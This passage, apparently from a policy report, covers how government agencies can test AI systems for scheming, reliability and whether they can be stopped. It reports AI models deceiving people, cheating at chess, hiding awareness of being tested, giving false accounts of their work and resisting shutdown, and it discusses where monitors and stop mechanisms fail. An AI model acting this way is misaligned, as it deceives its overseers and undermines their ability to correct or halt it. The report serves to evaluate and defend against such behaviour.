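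Testers can reply that they have to stage situations too rare to wait for. Crash tests are contrived too, and they make cars safer. But engineers can compare crash tests with many real accidents, while scheming tests have had little such comparison. Contrived tests are therefore a reasonable way to find behavior that developers should fix, but a poor way to predict how often it will happen in real use.

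Much of the early evidence also relied on weak statistics or inadequate controls. In a well-known anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and deceive him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In a chess study, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, which is strong evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, some of which could have been poor play.

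Defenders of anecdotes say that a single case can show what a model is capable of. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can highlight worst cases but want to know whether the behavior recurs. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may have cheated or made a mistake, and it takes more calls to tell which. The study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, published two months after Summerfield and colleagues' critique, answered part of that critique by counting covert actions and making controlled edits to the model's reasoning.

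Summerfield and colleagues also object to loaded descriptions of models as "pretending" or as "willing" to cause harm. They compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance is little evidence of how he behaves offstage. Testers can avoid much of this problem by describing what happened, such as that the agent reported a spending cut it had not made. But they still need to distinguish strategy from error, because the two need different remedies. Random errors should be about as common whether or not they help the agent reach its goal. If false reports cluster where they help the agent and where checks are weakest, strategy becomes a more plausible explanation.

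Some studies instructed a model to underperform and then reported that it did. Summerfield and colleagues argue that this may show only that models follow instructions. They worry much less about a model that can scheme if it has no propensity to do so, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This reasoning is less reassuring in defense, where an adversary may be able to hide instructions in a document the model reads.

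### What a clean result is worth

Finding no unintended aims does not prove that a model has none, so Apollo Research also wants agencies to test the controls around the model. A clean result still has some value, which depends on how likely the tests were to catch a model with such aims.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden tendency to scheme. If the tests detect half of the models with this tendency and never flag a model without it, a clean result lowers that chance to about 5 percent. If they detect only one in ten, the chance is still about 9 percent. Testers can estimate the detection rate by training a model to misbehave in a known way and asking a separate team to find the problem. But this estimate may be too high, because a deliberately planted fault could be easier to find than one that arose during ordinary training.

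No standard test has a known rate of detecting models that pursue unintended aims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. AI companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

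### Access to the model's internals

In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need more than black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Evaluators who can also read a model's written reasoning may find remarks about being tested, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for stated awareness. Using another method, which translates internal activity into text, Anthropic found such unspoken signs 16 percent of the time.

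Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the model's unedited reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards and permission to train the model further. They should also see the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. When Anthropic tried suppressing this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehavior became more common.

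Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it evaluates models for developers, but its main point is sound. The experiment that showed the effect of evaluation awareness on o3 required editing the model's reasoning, so an agency with only ordinary customer access could not repeat it.

Access to a model's internals wouldn't settle whether it pursues unintended aims, because people still have to interpret what they find. In 2024, Apollo Research wrote that no existing interpretability technique was robust enough to support a safety case. Methods have since improved, but a reading of 6.5 or 16 percent is still an imperfect estimate. Deeper access could also expose a developer's trade secrets or the model itself to theft. Apollo Research suggests doing such work in isolated environments, which companies and evaluators would first have to build.

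Evaluators may also need earlier access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a developer's own staff can use a model long before its release, so a test of the finished version may come after the first opportunity for harm. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer should be able to make four claims, and clean results from behavioral tests support only one of them. The other three are that training did not reward subverting the developer's controls, that the model never attempted to subvert them during internal use, and that people would detect reasoning aimed at subverting them.

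OpenAI has agreed to a four-month trial in which six evaluators will work inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The evaluators may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Such access may become more important, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that help people catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening.

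### An outside review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses both test results and other evidence to support an argument about the company's own models. On misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It thinks severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and it expects its safeguards to limit some of the possible harm. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic's rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

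The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found that the report was far from sufficient to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

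METR described its review as relatively lightweight. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency that reads only the public version may therefore be more reassured than it should be.

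METR's reason for agreeing also matters to agencies, because limited capabilities can make a model low-risk without making it reliable. That protection weakens when a developer releases a more capable model. It can also weaken when an agency gives the same model new tools or permissions, so the agency should reassess the risk each time it does so.

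## Testing whether a system can be stopped, corrected or withdrawn

Tests before deployment will miss some faults, so an agency also has to know how much damage a faulty system could do before people get it under control. Measuring how long the system takes to shut down covers only part of this. Someone first has to notice the behavior and decide that it justifies a stop. After the stop command, the system has to reach a safe state, and staff have to restore the service, possibly with an earlier version.

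The White House's June 2026 memorandum defines "AI incident response" as "preparation, detection, analysis, remediation, and recovery" from degraded performance or lost or leaked data. The definition doesn't mention stopping the system. It may not cover an agent that quickly and accurately does something nobody asked for, since its performance hasn't degraded. None of the memorandum's published orders uses the term, so the definition creates no duty by itself.

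### What to measure at each step

| Step | What testers measure | A common way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Share of planted faults detected, false alarms, delay | The monitor looks only for familiar faults |
| Deciding | Time from alarm to decision, share of correct decisions | Nobody on duty has the authority to stop the system |
| Stopping | Share of stop commands that work, time until the last action | The command misses a running copy |
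| Reaching a safe state | Tasks left half done, harm after the stop | Records no longer match one another |
| Restoring | Time to resume, work lost, test results for the restored version | The earlier version no longer runs |

A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything catches every fault. If an agent performs 20 actions a minute, or 28,800 a day, and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff get about 29 false alarms a day. If the agent misbehaves about once a month, staff will dismiss more than 800 false alarms for each real one. Testers should also plant faults that the monitor's designers never considered. For example, a filter for oversized orders won't catch an agent that orders the right quantity from the wrong supplier.

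Drills often understate how long it takes to decide to stop a system, because everyone taking part knows that a stop is coming. Averages can also hide long delays. If staff decide in two minutes nine times out of ten but take 32 minutes the tenth time, because the alarm comes at night and the duty officer has to wake someone up, the average is still only five minutes.

An agency can save time by agreeing beforehand on when to stop a system. If an unnecessary stop costs $2,000 in delayed work and a real fault left running costs $100,000, it makes sense to stop whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 2 percent. When staff get 800 false alarms for each real one, that chance is only about 0.1 percent. They need a better monitor or a quick second check before such a rule is useful.

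NIST's clause on deactivation calls for a working mechanism and people who understand their responsibilities, and a drill can test both. It takes many drills to show that a stop command is dependable, because ten successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of one in four. Some drills should happen under bad conditions, such as a congested network and a night-shift clerk who has only the written procedure.

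Stopping the software isn't always safe. Cutting power to a drone in flight makes it fall. An office agent stopped while moving a part's record between databases may have deleted it from one without yet adding it to the other, so the part disappears from the base's records. Testers can interrupt the agent at random moments, count the tasks it leaves half done and add up any resulting harm.

Restoring an earlier model also doesn't undo what the later one did. Staff still have to correct the records, and if the agent keeps notes for later use, the restored version may read the bad ones. Staff should rerun the acceptance tests on the restored version, because the data and software around it may have changed since it last ran.

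### A worked example

Suppose an agent that performs 20 actions a minute starts entering wrong part numbers. The monitor takes three minutes to raise an alarm, the duty officer takes five to decide, and stopping the agent takes one. The agent performs 180 actions in those nine minutes.

But the monitor catches only 80 percent of such faults. The rest run until a daily audit, by which time the agent may have performed 28,800 actions. The average is therefore 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 28,800, or about 5,900 actions per fault, and the missed faults account for 98 percent of that average.

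| Change to the example | Average actions per fault |
|---|---|
| None | 5,904 |
| The officer decides in half the time | 5,864 |
| The stop command fails one time in twenty | 7,049 |
| The monitor catches 90 percent of faults | 3,042 |
| Staff audit every six hours | 1,584 |
| The monitor catches 90 percent and staff audit every six hours | 882 |

A vendor who advertises a one-second off switch is shortening the smallest part of the time between a fault and shutdown. More frequent audits shorten that time much more, though they are less impressive in a demonstration.

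The calculation assumes that every missed fault begins right after an audit and that the next audit always finds it. If faults begin at random times, the missed ones run for half a day on average, and the overall figure falls to about 3,000. If the audit misses some of these faults, the figure rises.

Four in five faults end after 180 actions, but the fifth may continue for 28,800, so no actual incident is close to the average. If a clerk needs two minutes to reverse each action, cleanup takes six hours in the common case and 960 hours, or 24 working weeks, in the rare one.

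An agency can also limit the damage from faults that its monitor misses. It could give the agent a budget of 1,000 actions, after which the agent halts until a person has checked its work and renewed the budget. If the check finds the missed faults, the average drops to at most 344 actions. A person would have to do this check every 50 minutes. A budget doesn't help when a single action does the damage, such as sending a classified file to an outside address. Such actions need to be held before they take effect, like the spare-parts orders that wait in a queue for an hour.

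### Limits and overrides in the weapons directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), is the most developed federal example of governability. It requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A weapon that has lost contact with its operator can still end the engagement.

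The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions eight years before the 2020 AI principles. The 2023 revision kept this requirement and added that the interface should make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It also required that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, traces this last requirement to the AI principles.

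A clear procedure may not work in practice. A well-written manual could satisfy the clause's literal wording even if jamming kept the deactivation command from reaching the weapon. The directive is stricter about "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The time limit therefore depends on the harm done in the meantime, which is the right way to set it.

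Not every autonomous weapon needs an operator to supervise it. Congressional Research Service (2026), a report from Congress's research arm, explains that "human judgment" over the use of force can consist of assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The defense commentary site War on the Rocks notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. But the directive gives programs a reason to build in an override, because certain defensive weapons that have one can skip a review by three senior officials.

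The directive defines failure broadly, as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an inability to perform as designed. Possible causes include jamming, coding errors and poor interaction between people and machines. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that this list was repeated from the earlier version. Because perceived failures count, testers can treat an operator's needless shutdown of a working weapon as a problem to fix. The definition also states that minimizing failures does not mean never engaging targets, so a program can't claim a perfect safety record for a weapon that doesn't fire when it should.

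The Department of Defense requires analysis of unanticipated behavior and proof that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. For weapons that need the senior review, officials must verify before fielding that tests have shown engineers can reprogram them fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behavior. Rapid reprogramming is a useful addition to governability because a unit that can only switch a weapon off must go without it until engineers find a fix. After later software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

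The directive sets no maximum time for detecting a fault, stopping a weapon or reprogramming it. It leaves the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee research priorities that include minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

### The update ordered in 2026

The update was due by September 3, 2026, with annual reviews after that. Just Security reported that it was still pending in late July, so a program office should check the Pentagon's directives website before relying on the 2023 clauses. The White House memorandum orders no specific change to the clauses on testing, failure or deactivation. It calls for an update that keeps pace with AI, respects the chain of command and fits the administration's policy, which includes faster adoption.

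That last aim worries some in Congress. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should go further and count software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would make it harder to argue that the deactivation clause covers only the drone or missile. It would also complicate the clause, because many weapons might share the same software, and an operator who stopped it could disarm all of them at once.

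The Secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of modifying the directive and explain why. A newer law, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, sets the same deadline for reporting any waiver under the directive "or any successor directive". The report must include the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Under the 2023 text, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the general rules on testing and operator interfaces still apply.

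### Why language-model agents are harder to stop

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to cyberspace capabilities or to systems that aren't weapons, so it covers neither the summary tool nor the ordering agent. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Agencies can apply the directive's ideas to language-model agents, though some of those ideas need adapting.

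One example is a limit on time and area. An agent has no physical location, so its limits have to cover the accounts it may use, the money it may spend and the hours it may run.

Stopping an agent is also harder when an agency runs hundreds of copies, some of them started by other agents. If a stop command reaches each of 100 copies with 99 percent probability, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one copy keeps running is 63 percent. If all 100 share a fault, they perform 18,000 actions in the nine minutes of the worked example. Cutting off something that every copy needs, such as a shared account, is usually safer than sending each copy a stop command. A drill should end with a count of the copies still active.

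An agent's work can also have effects after the agent stops. It may have scheduled emails, placed orders or started jobs on another company's servers, all of which can proceed without the model. Staff need a record of each of these actions and a way to cancel it. Testers should record when the last effect occurs in the outside world, which may be hours after the model's last output.

An agency that stops a system also loses the work the system was doing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that AI processes information faster than any human team can. A unit that has reorganized around that speed may be unable to go back to working by hand, so its commander may hesitate to stop a system that clearly needs stopping.

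On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" all use of Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service, though his announcement gave the Department of Defense and some other users six months to stop. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* attributes the order to a dispute over contract terms. But a dangerous fault could force agencies to withdraw a system without six months to phase it out.

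An agency can prepare for stopping a model by working for a day without it, or with a substitute, and measuring how much work gets done. If an office produces 200 summaries a day with its tool and 40 without it, the commander knows before ordering a stop that it would reduce output by about 160 summaries a day. The agency also needs its own way to stop the system, separate from any ability the vendor has to switch off the model.

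### People who approve too readily

Human oversight works only if people pay attention, and there is long-standing evidence that automation makes this harder. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

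Expertise makes people less likely to accept an AI's wrong suggestion, but experts still often do. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 and 20 percent correctly. Neither experiment involved stopping an agent, so the percentages won't carry over directly, but both show people missing errors they could have caught.

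*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. The users may be careless, or most of the requests may be fine. Planting some bad requests would settle the question. If users approve 93 percent of ordinary requests and 90 percent of the planted ones, their approval adds almost no protection.

Anthropic responded by letting a second model make many of these decisions. In the company's tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. This kind of check isn't affected by fatigue, but it can miss the same problems as the agent, and a 17 percent miss rate is high when missed cases do most of the damage.

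Asking people to approve fewer actions may help more. If an agent takes 20 actions a minute and a clerk has to approve each one, she has three seconds per decision. If the agency requires approval only for irreversible actions, and those make up 1 percent of the total, she gets one request every five minutes on average and has time to read it.

### Whether a model accepts being stopped

A stop can also fail because the model interferes with it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research found that several leading models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in some conditions up to 97 percent of the time. Some models did so even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, including how clearly they required the model to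 allow the shutdown.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the same behavior disappeared in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. This suggests that much of the resistance came from models trying to finish their work under conflicting instructions, and gives little support to the idea that they were trying to survive. The comparison Summerfield and colleagues proposed, in which the instructions conflict over something harmless, would help separate the two explanations.

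The cause matters less to an agency than the result, because an agent that blocks its own shutdown does the same damage whatever the reason. These models are also all older than the ones agencies can now buy, so testers have to repeat the measurement for each new model. Clear instructions are easy to write and evidently help, and every agent's instructions should give shutdown priority. But instructions will sometimes conflict in daily use in ways that nobody planned, so the agent should also have no permission to change the stop mechanism. Apollo Research also recommends testing whether an agency's safeguards would contain a misaligned model.

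## Test stages and the documents that show the requirements are met

An agency must decide when to test whether a system makes errors, misbehaves or can be stopped, who will run the tests and what records to keep. Defense programs usually test in two stages. Developmental testing takes place in controlled conditions while engineers build or adapt a system. In operational testing, real users work with the system in realistic conditions. The records matter because the official who approves a system has rarely run any of the tests, and whoever decides years later whether to withdraw it may never have met the testers.

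### What each stage can show

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications and its contract, according to the National Academies' Air Force study *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). It covers components and their integration as well as the finished product. For aircraft, it focuses on whether they are safe to fly, while operational testing focuses on tactics and ways of operating. For the summary tool, developmental testers would run stored reports through the software, introduce faults on purpose and measure how quickly the off switch works. Because they control the conditions, they can repeat a failed run to find out whether the model or the fetching software caused the failure.

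Operational testing shows what happens when analysts depend on the tool. Suppose the tool makes one serious error a day in its summaries, both in testing and in use. Over ten working days, analysts checking the summaries in a quiet test room catch eight of the ten errors and miss two. In a busy office, the same analysts miss seven.

However, an operational test can easily miss rare failures. A pilot of 1,000 summaries has only a 39 percent chance of including a type of failure that occurs once in 2,000 uses. Developmental testers can deliberately create the rare conditions that cause such failures.

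*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its users, and consider the consequences of possible errors. One suggested measure is how often a system "performed unintended tasks", which bears on both reliability and governability. Testers must also consider the five ethical principles, but the manual refers them to the Responsible AI Toolkit for the specifics.

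The manual is more exact about data. Developers may see the ordinary test data, but testers must withhold an independent test set from them. This set must share no examples with the training and tuning data, and it must allow for erroneous inputs. The rule works well for a model that a program trains itself, but for a commercial language model, the agency again needs reports that the developer could not have obtained.

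The manual's main weakness is that it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and does not apply to generative AI. Read literally, it therefore leaves out both the summary tool and an ordering agent built on a language model. A program office can still follow it voluntarily, and much of it transfers easily. For example, withholding test data makes sense for any kind of model. The department planned to extend the manual once test procedures for generative AI matured, so the office should first check whether it has been reissued since December 2024.

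### The master plan

A Test and Evaluation Master Plan describes the structure and objectives of a program's testing, and the resources for each phase, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. Some programs write a test strategy instead. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) replaced the department's 2017 guidebook on master plans.

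Programs on the Pentagon's test oversight lists need senior test officials outside the program to approve their test plans. The armed services approve the test plans of other programs. A document summarizer is unlikely to be on an oversight list, so the officials who approve its pass criteria may work for the organization that wants the tool.

Apollo Research recommends that agencies set their expectations for scheming and control tests in advance in the master plan, along with a minimum procedure for running them. Testers would then compare the results of both stages with those expectations. For the summary tool, the plan might require that the model give a false account of its own work in at most 2 percent of staged runs.

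Attempts to disable the stop mechanism need a different rule, because a low average rate offers little reassurance. The plan could require testers to halt after a single attempt until someone has explained it. Officials can still lower a standard after seeing bad results, but they have to amend a signed document, which makes the change easier for an auditor to find.

### Running the same tests twice

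Apollo Research proposes that agencies run scheming and control tests during developmental testing and repeat them during operational testing. The operational tests would begin in low-stakes settings, where the model has few permissions, handles unclassified information and can do little harm. Agencies would move to higher stakes gradually. If a model did something worrying, they would send it back to developmental testing for closer inspection.

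The agent that orders spare parts could start by proposing orders for a clerk to place. After some weeks it might buy office supplies on its own, and only later aircraft parts. Starting this way limits the harm a fault can do before the agency has seen how the agent behaves.

Repeating the same tests also lets the agency compare the stages. If an agent makes false reports in 2 of 500 developmental runs and 6 of 500 operational runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for an increase from 10 to 30. The agent may have recognized the earlier runs as tests, or something in the live system may have encouraged false reports.

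A model might behave well in low-stakes work but misbehave when it has more to gain, so good behavior with office supplies is weak evidence that it will behave well with aircraft parts. Unclassified documents may also differ from classified ones in style and content, so the agency has to repeat its reliability tests when it moves to classified reports.

Tests in a live system can contaminate real work. If testers plant a false report of a missile launch to see how the tool handles it and forget to remove it, the report could end up in a briefing. Testers need to mark every planted item and confirm afterward that they have removed it.

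When a model is sent back for repair, engineers may train it to behave well in the scenario that exposed the problem without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Testers should therefore reserve some scenarios, much as independent test data is withheld under the Pentagon's manual. If the repaired model passes the old scenario but fails the reserved ones, the repair was too narrow.

The proposal is sensible, and a careful program would do some of it anyway. It is harder to write scenarios that a capable model won't recognize as tests. Apollo Research leaves agencies to decide what failure rate is acceptable and when a system is ready for higher-stakes use.

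### The Pentagon's frameworks and toolkits

In May 2024, the CDAO published four frameworks to help programs write a test strategy. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines each in a sentence. Applied to the summary tool, they lead to questions like these:

| Framework | What testers evaluate | A question about reliability | A question about governability |
|---|---|---|---|
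| AI model | The model and its data, given the needs of the mission | How often does the model change a report's meaning? | Does the model interfere with an order to stop? |
| Systems integration | The model inside the system, including its security and compatibility | Does the fetching software deliver every page? | Does the off switch reach every running copy? |
| Human systems integration | Whether the system helps people understand a situation and make decisions | Do analysts notice a missing caveat? | Does the duty officer know when to stop the tool? |
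| Operational | Representative missions in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries | Does the tool stay within its error limits in a busy week? | Can staff withdraw the tool and keep working? |

The CDAO's short definitions mention reliability only under systems integration, and none mentions stopping a system. A team that wants evidence of governability therefore has to include questions about stopping the system in its test strategy. The frameworks appear to be current, since the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, has a section on them, and the CDAO still listed all four on its testing page in July 2026. On that page, the CDAO also prompts programs to consider whether they have feedback loops for improving a model after evaluation, and how they document and communicate the results.

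The Responsible AI Toolkit, released in November 2023, is meant to help programs apply the ethical principles. The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* calls it the cornerstone of a strategy with 64 lines of effort. The CDAO based the toolkit partly on NIST's AI framework and on worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The CDAO described the November 2023 version as a "minimum viable product", meaning a first release that is just complete enough to use.

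A version for generative AI followed on December 11, 2024, two days after the manual that excludes generative AI took effect. According to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), this version keeps the structure of the original, adds or modifies questions and includes 33 additional tools. The CDAO intends it as a technical resource, so the manual's binding procedures still do not cover generative AI.

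Project leaders work through the toolkit in the order of a product's life, starting with a prescreening guide that helps them decide whether generative AI suits the task. That decision may improve reliability more than any later test. For example, if analysts mainly need to find the important passages in a long report, a tool that highlights them in the original avoids the risk of made-up sentences in a generated summary.

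At each later stage, reliability and governability require different answers. Before development or purchase, the project leader of the summary tool would have to state its intended use and name the person who may stop it. During testing, she would need error rates and the results of a stop drill. Before fielding the tool, she would have to show that analysts know its limits and that someone is on duty to act on an alarm. Once the tool is in service, she would need monitoring results and a record of each intervention.

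The CDAO promised regular updates and planned to merge the generative AI material into the toolkit's interactive web version, but it announced no later edition on its blog through August 2025. The Pentagon has since changed what it means by "Responsible AI", so a project leader should ask the office which questions still apply. The leader should also attach the test results to the answers, because a "yes" beside a question about shutdown does not show that the system can be shut down.

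### From a list of risks to an assurance case

MITRE's *AI Assurance*, by Robbins, Eris and colleagues, describes a more general, repeatable process for discovering, assessing and managing risk, designed to adapt to different settings and sectors.

For the summary tool, a team might discover by talking to analysts that the tool sometimes drops the last pages of long reports. It would assess the risk by running a batch of long reports and counting the missing pages. Engineers could then manage the risk with a page counter that blocks any incomplete summary, and the team would rerun the batch to check the fix. When the vendor replaced the model, the team would start again. Using the same process makes two agencies' records easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that both will find the same risks, because a team that never talks to analysts might not hear about the missing pages.

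The team can then use its results in an assurance case. The main claim might be that the summary tool, in its defined use, changes the meaning of fewer than one report in 1,000. The direct evidence could be a trial on 3,200 fresh reports in which graders found no such error.

The argument connects the trial to the claim, and it depends on four further statements. Each needs evidence of its own.

| Supporting statement | Evidence |
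|---|---|
| The test reports resemble the reports in daily use | A record of how testers drew the sample |
| The graders would have caught most errors | Their results on summaries with planted errors |
| The tested version is the one in service | A log of the model, instruction and software versions |
| The model behaves in service as it did in the test | Comparisons between test stages, and later monitoring |

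If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of the four statements, and her doubts about them are unrelated, she should be only about 81 percent sure that all four are true. More trials would not help with this. If she most doubts that the sample resembles daily work, the agency would do better to spend its money on a more representative sample.

Writing the argument down also helps critics see where to object. A reviewer given only an error rate may just reply that testing looked thorough, but a reviewer of this case can ask to see the version log. Jane Pinelis, then the CDAO's chief of AI assurance, pointed out in the CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) that different stakeholders need different levels of assurance, arguments and evidence. A commander may need only the claim and the tool's known limits, while the engineer who maintains the tool needs the full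 argument and all the evidence.

An assurance case can still mislead, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. They may collect evidence for each claim without looking hard for evidence against it. The agency can reduce this risk by having someone else look for flaws in the argument and giving them the time and access to run new tests.

### What Directive 505 requires agencies to record

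Directive 505 makes parts of this record compulsory for intelligence agencies, if its provisions survived the president's rescission of the memorandum behind it. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires an agency's AI and the associated hardware, software and data to be auditable for performance and compliance. The agency must audit the AI periodically, and its personnel must be able to review and verify the results. The directive sets no interval for these audits and allows an agency to audit itself.

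Agencies must track an AI's provenance (where it came from and how it has changed) throughout its life. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must designate a registry as a central inventory of models, and each agency must then document and register its own. If one agency found that a model version drops negations from translated text, the registry could help it find other agencies that use the same version. Agencies may keep entries that are too sensitive to share widely in separate registries.

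The registry covers models, so it may include little about the rest of each system. Two agencies could register the same model and use it with very different safeguards. How much an entry covers beyond the model depends on what the chief AI officer requires.

The directive also calls for minimum standards for documenting training data, including data that an agency procures with a model. These standards must cover at least synthetic data and data that someone has altered or filled in. The file should also include the results of the continued tests for performance shifts that the directive requires, and the approval that staff need from their agency's chief AI officer before they attack a model as part of a test.

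The directive doesn't apply when an agency evaluates a product only to decide whether to buy it. If officials reject a model because it fabricated sources, the directive doesn't require them to tell another agency that is considering the same model. It also largely exempts free public AI that an agency uses unmodified and under the same terms as the public, although the risk management rules still apply.

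### A file for the summary tool

Suppose the agency has finished testing its document-summary assistant and has to decide whether to field it. The model is a commercial one that runs on the developer's servers. The results are invented, but the file could look like this:

| Part of the file | What the agency records | What only the developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Trained analysts summarizing English reports of 2 to 40 pages from three offices | Tasks for which its own tests found the model unsuitable |
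| Data and version record | Model name, settings, standing instruction, fetching software and any data used to adapt the tool | Sources of the original training data, and any change to the model behind the same name |
| Reliability results | 3,200 reports, with no changed meanings and 18 missing main findings | Whether the model trained on the public tests the developer cites |
| Misbehavior tests | False accounts of its own work in 2 of 500 developmental runs and 3 of 500 operational runs | Unedited reasoning, internal activity and versions with fewer safeguards |
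| Stop drill | Time to notice, decide and stop, with a count of copies still running | Whether any job continues on its servers after the stop |
| Known limits | More errors on scanned tables, and no tests on handwriting | Failures that other customers have reported |
| Monitoring plan | 50 random summaries graded each week, with a log of report lengths, formats and sources | Faults that it discovers after release |
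| Retesting and withdrawal | The events that require either, and who decides | Notice before it replaces or retires the model |

Graders caught 95 percent of the errors that testers planted, so the agency has to adjust the reliability results for errors they missed. With that adjustment, the upper bound on changed meanings is 0.099 percent, just under the agency's limit of 0.1 percent. The upper bound on missing main findings is about 0.9 percent, against a limit of 1 percent. The file should state that a single changed meaning would have put the tool over the 0.1 percent limit.

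If checking one summary takes ten minutes, checking 3,200 would take one analyst about 13 working weeks. An agency could collect much of this evidence during an operational pilot, when analysts have to read the original reports anyway. At 200 summaries a day, the pilot would have to run for 16 working days, with no change to the tool during that time.

The misbehavior results meet the 2 percent limit in the master plan, because their upper bounds are about 1.3 percent for the developmental runs and 1.6 percent for the operational ones. The results don't show how often the model would give false accounts in ordinary use. The agency should keep a record of all five runs and try to find out whether the false accounts were mistakes or gained the model something.

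The agency should retest the tool after a new model version, a changed instruction or a new source of reports. It also needs a rule for withdrawing the tool, which might apply whenever graders find two changed meanings within four weeks. Graders check 200 summaries in that time, so a tool exactly at the 0.1 percent limit would be withdrawn in fewer than one in fifty four-week periods. If the true rate rose to 1 percent, the rule would lead to withdrawal within four weeks only about 60 percent of the time.

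The file remains useful after staff withdraw the tool. Directive 505 requires agencies to preserve the link between an AI's inputs and outputs as far as practicable. Suppose staff learn after the withdrawal that the tool misread scanned tables during its last 30 working days, when it produced 6,000 summaries. If the log shows that only 600 came from scans, analysts can recheck those and the assessments that relied on them.

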